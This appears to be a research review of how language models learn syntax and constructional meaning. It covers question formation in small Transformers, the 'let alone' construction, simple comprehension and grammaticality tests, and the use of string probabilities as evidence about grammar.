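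None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. Copying a statement does not show which auxiliary moves in a question, so this evidence was indirect, the kind that critics of Chomsky's argument have in mind. Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to what the network has to predict. If clauses only follow one another, the network can often predict a verb's form from the word just before it. An interrupting clause puts a varying number of words between the verb and its subject, so tracking phrases becomes more efficient.

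This may partly explain Yedetore and colleagues' results. Sentences in their corpus average about five words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia, so they have little room for one clause inside another.

Mixed training data made the outcome depend on the random seed. Qin and colleagues measured each network's stability by averaging the change in its disambiguating score between checks made every 2,000 training steps. The networks with stable scores all ended at 100% or 0%, while the others' scores were still moving between the two. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different grammatical structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to the structures they had seen but could not extend it to new ones. With 50 or more structures, they reliably adopted it as a general rule. Both kinds of network would get a perfect score on a test that used only familiar structures.

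Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 networks per setting and found the same split. When 10% of the copied statements were of the kind that favours the hierarchical rule, some runs scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements were of that kind, some runs learned the linear rule. When 90% were, nearly all the three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. An average of about 75%, like the one for Ahuja and colleagues' language models, could come from either pattern, and only the scores of individual runs can distinguish them. Other researchers have looked for signs of the rule in the attention patterns of 79 question-formation models.

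### Which verb does "can" belong to?

These tests check the words of a question, but the two rules sometimes produce the same words. The hierarchical rule forms "Can eagles that fly swim?" from "Eagles that fly can swim", and the linear rule forms it from "Eagles that can fly swim". A high probability for this question therefore doesn't show which statement the model connects it with. Yedetore and colleagues avoided the problem by using auxiliaries that need different verb forms. "Has" goes with "seen" and "did" goes with "try", so the verbs show which auxiliary has moved.

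An interpretation probe asks the model directly which verb "can" belongs to in "Can eagles that fly swim?" The answer "swim" fits the hierarchical rule and "fly" fits the linear one. A judgement of grammaticality cannot provide this information, but the probe needs controls. A model could answer "fly" because eagles are known for flying, or "swim" because it is the last verb. In "Can eagles that swim fly?", the verbs are reversed, so a model that relies on what eagles usually do gets the right answer for the wrong reason. A model that always picks the last verb gets "Can eagles catch fish that swim?" wrong, since "can" belongs to "catch". Only a model that answers all three correctly has avoided both shortcuts.

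Meaning may also help during training, because it shows which verb an auxiliary belongs to when the word order does not. Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim studied this in *Semantic training signals promote hierarchical syntactic generalization in transformers* (2024). Yang and colleagues list it among several studies in which changing the training improved how networks form questions. Most of those gains come from artificial sentences, so they are not yet evidence about what children do.

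Another behavioural test looks for sentence structure in a large model without asking it about grammar. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) showed people and ChatGPT a demonstration in which words were removed from a sentence, then had them remove words from a new one. The researchers repeated this with many demonstrations and worked out which constituency tree, a division of the sentence into nested phrases, best explained the deletions. A tree explains a deletion if the removed words are exactly one of its phrases. For "John found the cat", the tree that groups "found the cat" explained the deletions better than the one that groups "John found".

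The trees explained about 80% of the deletions for both people and ChatGPT, well above chance. Some of this fit is automatic, because the researchers built the trees from the same deletions. The stronger evidence is that the trees resembled those that linguists draw and, like them, branched to the right more in English than in Chinese. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour depends on phrases, because deleting words at random or deleting a fixed number of them would not produce such trees. A model can have grammatical information and fail to use it, as BERT did with entailment, so this is only indirect evidence about how ChatGPT forms questions.

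### Human-scale data and large models

Yang and colleagues returned to realistic text in 2026, with training sets of 10 to 100 million words. Children hear very roughly 10 to 50 million words by age five. One version of the child-style text mixed transcribed speech with simple writing, and another left out the sentences that directly support the correct rule. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the two sentences in minimal pairs such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?". The benchmark also covers three other phenomena, including island constraints, which limit where a question word can come from.

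The table gives the percentage of question pairs that each model got right, where chance is 50%. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, so it cannot represent a whole sentence.

| Model and training text | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, child-style, direct evidence removed | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | – |
| Transformer, child-style | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
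| Transformer, Wikipedia | 61.0 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| 5-gram, child-style, direct evidence removed | 60.7 | 56.8 | 56.9 | – |
| 5-gram, child-style | 51.5 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 57.5 |

Yang and colleagues take above-chance scores by Transformers trained without direct evidence as a sign that these models can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. This is hard to accept for questions, because a 5-gram model trained on the same text did better at all three training-set sizes. Local word combinations can evidently push the score above 50%. The Transformers also did not improve with more child-style text, and at 100 million words they were no longer reliably above chance.

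The paper's text also says that child-style training worked better than Wikipedia for questions, but the accuracies show the opposite. An advantage for Wikipedia would fit Qin and colleagues' finding about complex sentences, though the difference is small. Transformers whose attention the researchers had steered towards grammatical structure did somewhat better on questions when trained on 10 million words, so a structural bias may help.

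Larger models do much better. GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, got 78.7% of the question pairs right. GPT-5.4 got between 96.8% and 99.8%, depending on the type of relative clause. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 by asking it which of two sentences was grammatical, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

Large models could get these scores even if, like the small networks, they have no bias towards the right rule. Their training text contains ordinary questions that contradict the linear rule, and probably also linguists' discussions of this very example, so they could learn the right rule from direct evidence. The small networks of Ahuja, Qin and their colleagues had around 18 million parameters for this task and read only artificial sentences, with a vocabulary of 72 words in Qin and colleagues' case. Their training questions were ambiguous by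 design. A small network's failure on such data is therefore no reason to expect a large model to fail.

Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models or to models trained on many tasks. Variation between runs is particularly hard to check in large models, because training one from scratch dozens of times would cost too much. Researchers have only one run to test for most large models, so they cannot tell whether another run on the same text would have learned the same rule.

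## The meaning of "let alone"

The tests on questions mostly concern form, or which strings of words English allows. A speaker also knows what a form means, and a model could learn one without the other. The phrase "let alone" is useful for testing this because it is rare and linguists have described both its form and its meaning in detail.

In "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", the phrase joins two items much as "or" does, but it has limits that ordinary conjunctions lack:

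- It cannot join two complete clauses, as in "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone I couldn't afford the black sunglasses".
- It cannot appear in a cleft sentence, such as "It is the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses that I couldn't afford".
- It normally needs a negative, so "I could lift the orange crate let alone the green crate" is wrong.

"Let alone" places two items on a scale, with the second item higher. In "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", squid is the more unusual food, so if Max won't eat shrimp, he certainly won't eat squid. *Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions* (Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor, 1988) calls an expression idiomatic if someone could know everything else in the language and still not know it. "Let alone" fits this definition because nobody could work out its meaning from "let" and "alone". The paper's analysis helped found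 construction grammar, which treats pairings of form and meaning, called constructions, as the basic units of language.

Listeners do not need to know the scale in advance. In *An afterthought on let alone*, Cappelle, Dugas and Tobin give the example "Jacob doesn't even sit up yet, let alone Sophia", from which a listener infers that Sophia is younger than Jacob or behind in her development. They also found speakers who reverse the usual order, as in "walking, let alone sitting up", so a model's training text probably contains some examples that contradict the intended rule.

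### "The more, the more"

The contrast between form and meaning goes back to *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022), which studied sentences like "The more she practiced, the better she became". The paper tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of models that learn by filling in missing words.

To test form, they trained a simple classifier to decide from a model's internal activations whether a sentence contained the construction. Some pairs of sentences used the same words in a different order. For example, "The harder the two cats fight" can begin a sentence with the construction, while "The harder two fight the cats" normally cannot. The classifier could tell the two sentences in these pairs apart in every model from the third layer onwards. On more varied sentences from the web, it was at least 80% accurate from the middle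 layers onwards.

Their test of meaning was behavioural. The researchers gave a model the sentence "The stronger you are, the faster you are", followed by one of the same form linking "weaker" to "slower". The model was also given the fact that Terry was stronger than John, and had to fill the gap in "Therefore, Terry will be ___ than John". The researchers compared the probabilities of "faster" and "slower", so chance was 50%. Most RoBERTa and DeBERTa models scored close to that. The larger BERT got 37% right when the wrong adjective was the last one mentioned and 67% when the right one was, so it tended to repeat the more recent one.

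The researchers then swapped two adjectives so that stronger people were slower, which made "slower" the right answer. After the swap, the smallest DeBERTa went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 99.66% of cases, because it almost always preferred the same word whatever the sentences implied. Such a model scores 50% over the two versions, as does a model that guesses.

Weissweiler and colleagues tried to correct for such preferences by dividing each adjective's probability by its average probability in uninformative contexts. They concluded that accuracy stayed close to chance. This is true of DeBERTa, but one correction raised the larger RoBERTa's accuracy from 56% to 70%, and to 78% when the right adjective was the more recent. RoBERTa therefore seems to have learned something about the meaning, which its preferences partly hid.

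The two tests also measured different things. A classifier can find information that a model never uses, and BERT's errors on entailment suggest that unused grammatical information is common. Part of the gap could therefore come from information that the model has but doesn't use.

### Four versions of each sentence

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, tested models on both the form and the meaning of "let alone", using the probabilities the models gave to sentences. They trained two small Transformers, differing only in random seed, on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might encounter while growing up. "Let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times in that text.

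Each item that tests form has four versions. The example below tests the effect of removing the negative, and only the version with "let alone" and no negative is ungrammatical. The scores are invented, and a higher score means that the model rates the sentence as more acceptable.

| Connective | With the negative | Without the negative | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| let alone | Max couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box. (3.0) | Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box. (2.6) | 0.4 |
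| and | Max couldn't lift the red box and the blue box. (2.9) | Max could lift the red box and the blue box. (2.8) | 0.1 |

Removing a negative might make any sentence less probable, so the drop after "let alone" is not enough evidence on its own. The "and" sentences show how much removing the negative lowers the probability without the construction. The model passes this item because the drop is larger after "let alone" than after "and".

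The score is the syntactic log odds ratio, or SLOR. For a sentence w of N tokens that follows a context c, it is

S(w) = (1/N) · log [ p(w | c) / ∏ᵢ p_U(wᵢ) ]

where p is the probability the model gives the sentence and p_U(wᵢ) is the frequency of the i-th token in the training text. Dividing by the frequencies prevents rare words from lowering the score, and dividing by N prevents long sentences from doing so. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a log probability of −40 and its log frequencies add up to −70. Its SLOR is (−40 + 70)/10 = 3. If a rarer colour word lowers both numbers by 2, the SLOR is still 3. In the tests of form there is no preceding context, so c is empty.

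The drop for a connective ℓ is ΔS(ℓ) = S(unchanged sentence) − S(changed sentence). An item counts as correct if

ΔS(let alone) ≥ ΔS(and)

The researchers also swapped the colours in every item and required the model to be right in both orders. If it has a one in two chance of being right in each order, and the two results are independent, it passes 25% of the pairs by chance.

The items on meaning add a second sentence. After "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", the follow-up "The black sunglasses are more expensive than the red sunglasses" fits, but swapping the colours in the follow-up makes it contradict the first sentence. The first sentence is now the context c, and the researchers scored only the follow-up.

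| Test | Prediction for a competent model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Form: joining complete clauses | near 100% | 88.1% |
| Form: cleft sentence | near 100% | 96.5% |
| Form: removing the negative | near 100% | 98.6% |
| Control: joining verb phrases | near 25% | 31.1% |
| Control: joining shortened clauses | near 25% | 37.5% |
| Meaning: which item is higher on the scale | near 100% | 4.9% |

The control items are sentences such as "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone lift the red crate", which are grammatical with either connective. A model that penalised any change after "let alone" would have scored near 100% on them. The networks scored close to chance, which is good evidence that they had learned which changes the construction allows.

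GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 94.0% on meaning. It answered a question in a prompt, which does not measure quite the same thing as string probabilities, but its score shows that a model can solve the items.

### How a score falls below chance

A model guessing at random would score about 25% on meaning, so a score of 4.9% needs an explanation. Scivetti and colleagues do not give one, beyond observing that the networks had very little preference between the two follow-ups. Even a very small preference can produce a score this low if it is consistent.

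| First sentence | Follow-up that fits | Model that prefers "black is more expensive" | Model that prefers to repeat the order of the colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| red let alone black | black is more expensive | right | wrong |
| black let alone red | red is more expensive | wrong | wrong |

Neither model is ever right in both orders, so each scores 0%, even though the model with a colour preference is right half the time. The chance level of 25% applies only when the results for the two orders are independent.

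The comparison with "and" should remove a fixed preference for one follow-up, because the model has the same preference after both connectives. But in the example printed in the paper, the researchers subtract the two follow-ups' scores in opposite orders after the two connectives, so the preferences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model scores "black is more expensive" 0.1 higher after either sentence. The differences are then 0.1 for "let alone" and −0.1 for "and", and the item counts as correct. With the colours swapped, they are −0.1 and 0.1, so the item counts as wrong and the pair fails.

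Subtracting in the same direction would fully cancel a preference only if it were equally strong after "let alone" and "and". If it were 0.12 after "let alone" and 0.10 after "and", the remaining 0.02 would still favour the right answer in one order and the wrong answer in the other.

A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the networks had learned the opposite meaning, although learning it would also produce such a score. Counting the pairs with exactly one right answer would help to distinguish the opposite meaning from a colour preference, because a network with a colour preference would get one answer right in almost every pair, while one that had learned the opposite meaning would get both wrong.

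### Training without "let alone"

Fewer than 300 examples seems very little for learning three limits on form. To find out where the knowledge came from, Scivetti and colleagues removed sentences from the training text and trained new networks. They first removed the 2,312 sentences containing "let alone" or its close relatives "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention". In another version they also removed about 70,000 sentences, most of which contained simple comparisons using "more than" or "less than". In other versions they removed every sentence containing "let", every sentence containing "alone", or every sentence containing either word.

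| Removed from the training text | Complete clauses | Cleft | Negative | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone" and its relatives | 97.6% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 9.3% |
| These and simple comparisons | 92.1% | 88.9% | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Every "let" | 0.0% | 5.9% | 71.8% | 1.8% |
| Every "alone" | 0.0% | 5.0% | 85.5% | 3.8% |
| Every "let" and every "alone" | 0.0% | 7.7% | 62.9% | 6.4% |

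The networks followed the limits on the form of "let alone" even when they had never seen the construction, so they must have learned those limits from indirect evidence. Some small networks similarly learned the hierarchical rule for questions from centre-embedded statements. For "let alone", the indirect evidence depends on other uses of "let" and "alone", since without either word the scores on clauses and clefts collapsed.

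The test with the negative is weaker evidence. A network that had never seen "let" or "alone" still scored 62.9%, so it must have used something other than knowledge of the construction. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that "and" is slightly less natural in negative sentences, where speakers often use "or". This would reduce the drop after "and" and make the model look sensitive to "let alone". The same effect may account for part of the original 98.6% score.

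The filtered networks provide further evidence that 25% is an unreliable baseline. After "let alone" and related expressions were removed, the score on shortened clauses, a control item, rose to 58.1%. Swapping the colours barely affects a sentence's grammar, so a network's result is usually the same in both orders. On tests of form, this can push a score well above 25% or down to zero.

### A test with a natural scale

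Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, criticised the earlier test of meaning as arbitrary. The colours of an orange crate and a green crate don't indicate which is heavier, so the construction is the only clue. A model might fail because it has not learned what "let alone" means, or because it cannot place two colours on a scale. It might also interpret the construction correctly only when world knowledge supplies the scale.

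The criticism is fair about what a failure leaves open. But arbitrary items have an advantage, because a model cannot pass them by knowing about crates. People also make such inferences, as with Jacob and Sophia, so a model that fails lacks something that competent speakers have.

The new items use scales such as size, as in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". The follow-up is "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same sentence with "harder". Any model that knows about rocks should prefer "easier", whether or not it understands the construction. To separate the two, Scivetti and colleagues made the same comparison after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which implies nothing about which rock is harder to lift. Let

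ΔP = −log p(implausible follow-up | first sentence) + log p(plausible follow-up | first sentence)

ΔP measures how strongly the model prefers the plausible follow-up. An item counts as correct if ΔP is larger after "let alone" than after "or". For example, a model that favours "easier" by 2.0 after "or", because of what it has learned about rocks, passes if it favours "easier" by 2.5 after "let alone". The model doesn't have to get two orders right, so chance is 50%. Instead, the researchers balanced word choice and order across the items.

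A model could still pass if the construction only made it rely more on world knowledge, without indicating which item is higher. Scivetti and colleagues therefore also used the strange sentence "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model that interprets the construction correctly should move towards "harder", while one that only relies more on world knowledge should move towards "easier".

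They tested 36 models on "let alone" and its three relatives. The table gives average scores for some of the models. Chance is 50% in both score columns.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder | 68 million | 2 trillion | 92.9% | 32.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 3 billion | 84.9% | 49.6% |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 180 billion | 98.4% | 50.9% |
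| Pythia | 160 million | 260 billion | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Ettin decoder | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 96.7% | 56.9% |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |

In the new test, some models with as few as about 400 million parameters understood "let alone", although many larger models still did poorly. The 2025 results could have suggested that only a very large commercial model understands it. Most models below 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning. The clear exception was an Ettin encoder with 150 million parameters, which scored 78.0%. The larger RoBERTa model, with 355 million parameters, averaged 66.9%, which fits the partial knowledge of "the more, the more" that appeared after correction.

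It is hard to tell how much of this movement is due to better items. The 2025 networks had about 97 million parameters, and OPT-125M, which has the same design and a similar size, was still at chance on the new test, so the more natural scale did not reveal hidden understanding in a network of that kind. The lower boundary comes at least partly from testing medium-sized models, which the first experiment left out.

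### Why human-scale models fail

Scivetti and colleagues state that models trained on human-scale data fail all their tests of meaning, but all 36 models they list were trained on at least about 3 billion tokens of text, around 30 times the human-scale amount. The direct evidence on "let alone" in human-scale models therefore comes from the 2025 result and later work with other arbitrary items.

The failure of the 97-million-parameter networks cannot be blamed on their data alone, although a shortage of examples is one plausible cause. A small network can evidently fail even with hundreds of thousands of examples. "Let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in the text used to train all the Pythia models, or roughly 750,000 times in 260 billion tokens, yet the Pythia model with 160 million parameters scored 36.2%. When Scivetti and colleagues analysed the effects of size, training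 data and type of model together across the 36 models, only size had a significant effect.

Human-scale models also encode little knowledge of the world, and understanding a scale may depend on such knowledge. Scivetti and colleagues add that people learn language while pursuing goals with others and seeing the things they talk about, whereas these models learn only from text. Their experiments did not test whether such experience would help a model.

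### Form before meaning

The models that eventually scored above chance on the construction's meaning had learned its form much earlier. Scivetti and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model at 19 points in its training. Its scores on form peaked early. Its scores on BLiMP, a large set of minimal pairs covering many grammatical phenomena, also levelled off before its scores on meaning rose above chance.

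Between one saved version and the next, improvements in understanding the construction's meaning had a correlation of 0.48 with improvements in knowledge of physical relations, and almost none with improvements on its form. This does not establish that physical knowledge caused the understanding, since both could improve for some other reason.

The largest Pythia model followed a similar course on plausible and implausible items, so its understanding did not depend on world knowledge agreeing with the construction. Two Ettin models had early bursts of success on plausible items that they did not match on implausible ones. A test with only plausible items could have suggested that these models understood "let alone" long before they could apply it reliably.

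The order of learning may partly reflect differences between the tests. A test of form uses the probability of a single sentence, while a test of meaning requires the model to connect two sentences and work out a comparison. Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not claim that models necessarily learn form and meaning separately.

### Eight other constructions

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) found a similar order with different models and a wider range of constructions. Its benchmark has about 43,000 pairs covering nine constructions, including "let alone" and "the more, the more". For example, after "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", a model should prefer "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa" to the same sentence with the names swapped.

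Names have no natural scale, so these "let alone" items are as arbitrary as the coloured crates. Still, across 896 benchmark items from all nine constructions, the majority answer of three native speakers was right 96.65% of the time. Human-scale models were near chance. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still failed on some constructions, while GPT-5 got most of them right. In the Pythia family, only the larger models improved substantially on "let alone" and "the more, the more".

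Oba and Sugawara also followed two versions of OLMo 2 through training. By about 50 billion tokens, the models had solved roughly 80% of the phenomena in BLiMP and improved little afterwards. Their scores on meaning rose gradually until the end of training.

Swapping the names showed how the models were answering during training. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model might correctly name Gianna as the person who provided the receipt, but still choose Gianna when the names are swapped. Oba and Sugawara measured this bias as the difference between scores on the original and swapped items. It was small early in training, when the models were guessing, grew as they came to rely on shortcuts, and shrank again as they became more accurate. *CxMP* scores each order separately, so a model with a fixed preference averages about 50%, the same as one that guesses.

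A model can also guess a sentence's meaning from its words. If it relies on who usually teaches whom, it will get the roles wrong in "The student taught the teacher English". Oba and Sugawara tested four constructions that express who moved, gave or changed something, replacing the content words with invented ones. The scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance, so it had learned something about the constructions but had relied heavily on familiar words. In an earlier experiment, Edward Kako found that people can infer aspects of meaning from sentences of this kind.

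Some constructions look identical but mean different things. In "She hammered the metal flat", the hammering makes the metal flat. In "A famous emperor buried scholars alive", the scholars were already alive. In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) report that GPT-4o got 88% of ordinary inferences about constructions right, but only 64% when such lookalikes were involved. People scored 90% and 83% respectively. Models often give the rarer construction the meaning of the common one, and ordinary test items cannot reveal this shortcut from form to meaning.

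## Simple comprehension questions and what they measure

"Let alone" is a rare phrase, so a model could fail on it and still understand ordinary sentences. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) tested models on sentences kept as simple as possible. For example, after the statement "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", they asked "did Mary deceive Lucy?" The final version appeared in 2024, and other researchers soon disputed both the scores and what the questions measure.

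### Forty statements about who did what

The test has 40 questions, which use common verbs and no negation or pronouns. The expected answer is "yes" for half of them, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4, Google's Bard and Gemini, and two open models, Llama 2 and Falcon. They asked each model every question six times, three with no limit on length and three with an instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 people, each of whom answered 20 of the questions three times.

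As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 averaged 83% correct, Falcon and Llama 2 averaged 66%, and Bard scored below 50%. People did better and changed their answers less often. Falcon gave the same answer all three times for 83% of the questions and Gemini for 80%, though Gemini often repeated a wrong answer. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language, perhaps because they have no operation for building the meaning of a sentence from its parts.

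GPT-4's score of 83% is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, since a model insensitive to who did what should score close to 50%. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes, while GPT-4 made some. But the other 349 also made mistakes, so most people would fail by this standard too.

### Verbs such as "kiss"

One statement reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is "no", because nobody kisses Molly in the statement. But people who kiss someone often get a kiss back, and every question begins with "In this context", which prompts the reader to think about the situation. Dentella and colleagues acknowledged that some people might answer "yes" for this reason.

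In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) pointed out that 40% of the questions concern actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. People gave the expected answer less often to these questions, both in the original data and in a new experiment. Bard and Gemini, the two lowest-scoring models, also gave it less often. Someone who understood the sentence and reasonably inferred that the kiss was returned could give the same answer as someone who confused who kissed whom, and both answers would count as errors.

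These verbs cannot explain all the models' errors. If Bard had got every question about a returnable action wrong and all the others right, it would have scored 60%, but it scored below 50%.

Goldberg and colleagues also rescored the models' longer answers and judged that the original scoring of 25% of them had been too harsh or wrong. In one such answer, Llama 2 correctly said that Mary was not kissed, but gave as its reason that she had received the kisses. This should count as correct if the test is only about the answer, but it is very weak evidence that Llama 2 had worked out who kissed whom.

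### People who could not reread

Goldberg and colleagues suspected that people had done well in the original experiment by looking back at the statement after reading the question. They tested this in a preregistered experiment with 120 people. Half saw the statement and question on one page and gave the expected answer 85.2% of the time. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared and gave the expected answer 73.0% of the time. For one-word answers, Falcon scored 76%, GPT-4 81%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the paper also calls o1-mini, 100%.

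Goldberg and colleagues consider the second condition more natural, because people mainly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. But that condition also tests memory for up to five names. A language model doesn't have to remember them, because the statement is still in its input when it processes the question. The fairer comparison is therefore with people who could reread. They outperformed Falcon and GPT-4 but not o1, whose score is good evidence against the claim that language models in general cannot answer such questions.

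Goldberg and colleagues also compared the probabilities Llama 2 gave to the expected and unexpected answers, and the expected answer had the higher probability on every item. This is compatible with Llama 2's average of 66% in the original test, because a chat model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities. If Llama 2 gave the expected answer a probability of 0.66 on every item, it would score 100% when researchers compare probabilities and about 66% when they count its written answers. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how much more probable the expected answer was. Differences in the prompt may also have contributed to the gap between the two scores.

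### Eighty sentences and the word "grammatical"

A similar dispute concerns judgements of grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models had similar overall scores, but they answered "yes" at very different rates.

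Exactly half the sentences were grammatical, so these two figures determine the accuracy on each half. Accuracy on the grammatical sentences is the overall accuracy plus the share of "yes" answers, minus 50 percentage points. Accuracy on the ungrammatical sentences is the overall accuracy minus the share of "yes" answers, plus 50 points.

| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" answers | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
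|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

The pattern of the three models' errors in judging grammar is more informative than their overall scores, which are similarly poor. The model text-davinci-003 comes close to following the rule "always answer yes", while text-davinci-002 does not. The 80 people who took the same test were far better than the models at rejecting ungrammatical sentences.

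Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence to form a minimal pair, then compared the two sentences' probabilities. The models were right on all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people also scored only 47.1%. The more a model favoured a sentence over its counterpart, the more likely people were to accept it.

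They also gave the models the exact instructions people had received, to answer C for correct and N for not correct. Text-davinci-003 no longer showed a bias towards "yes", but its accuracy stayed near chance, so the bias alone had not caused its low score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

As with "kiss", the expected answers are open to dispute. Hu and colleagues note that 43% of people accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are ungrammatical according to the test. Goldberg and colleagues had people rate seven example sentences from the comprehension paper, and the average ratings did not match the linguists' classification for six of them. Linguists classify "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" as grammatical, for example, but people gave it an average of 1.44 on a seven-point scale.

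GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rated a new sentence of this kind 3 out of 7, but 7 when prompted for the rating a professional linguist would give. It also gave 7 to "The student the teacher the school had hired saw Kelly", which is missing a verb. This is consistent with a shortcut of predicting that linguists will accept any sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, but a single item can't establish that GPT-4o uses it.

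### Task demands

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use the concept of task demands, from developmental psychology, to explain why the format matters. Task demands are difficulties in a test that are separate from the ability it is meant to measure. For example, presenting sums as stories adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, because the person also has to understand the story. Larger numbers make the test harder too, but they don't add a task demand, because handling them is part of arithmetic.

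Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences in a minimal pair, then showed the model both sentences in a prompt and asked which was more grammatical. The models generally did better on the probability comparison, and the difference was usually smaller for larger models. The exceptions were the Pythia and OLMo families, whose answers to the prompt were close to chance at every size tested.

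A small model's failure on a prompted question is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability. But a researcher could blame the format for any failure, so to support that explanation the researcher needs a second test that changes only the format. Chance accuracy should also be the same in both tests. In another experiment, Hu and Frank compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. A model without the ability will sometimes guess the right choice but almost never write the right answer, so its scores would differ even if neither format hid an ability. The grammar experiment avoids this problem because chance accuracy is 50% in both formats.

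Whether a difficulty counts as a task demand depends on the claim being tested. Understanding a question is an extra difficulty if the claim is that a model has learned English grammar, but part of the ability if the claim is that it can answer people's questions. Dentella and colleagues chose comprehension questions for their later test because chat models are supposed to answer questions. Similarly, for people, a ban on rereading is a task demand in a test of understanding, but not in a test of how much they take in at first reading.

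### What string probability can show about grammar

Evelina Leivada and two colleagues from the grammar study replied that people can judge a sentence without seeing a counterpart. They argued that if probability is a guide to grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from the less probable ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026) why such a threshold need not exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar.

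In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether they make a grammatical error. Let P(m) be the probability of the message m, ε the small probability of an error, and K the number of different errors a speaker could make. In simplified form,

P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(sentence with one error) ≈ (ε/K) · P(m)

The two sentences in a minimal pair express roughly the same message, so dividing one sentence's probability by the other's cancels P(m) and isolates the error. The table uses invented probabilities and sets ε/K to 1/1,000.

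| Sentence | Grammatical? | P(m) | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He went to the store himself | yes | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| He went to the store herself | no | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Cordelia went to the store herself | yes | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| Cordelia went to the store himself | no | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its counterpart in both pairs. But no probability threshold separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, because the uncommon name Cordelia makes the third sentence less probable than the second, even though only the third is grammatical.

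Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, the scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The probability that a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75, even after they corrected for sentence length and word frequency. Chance would be 0.5 and perfect separation would be 1.

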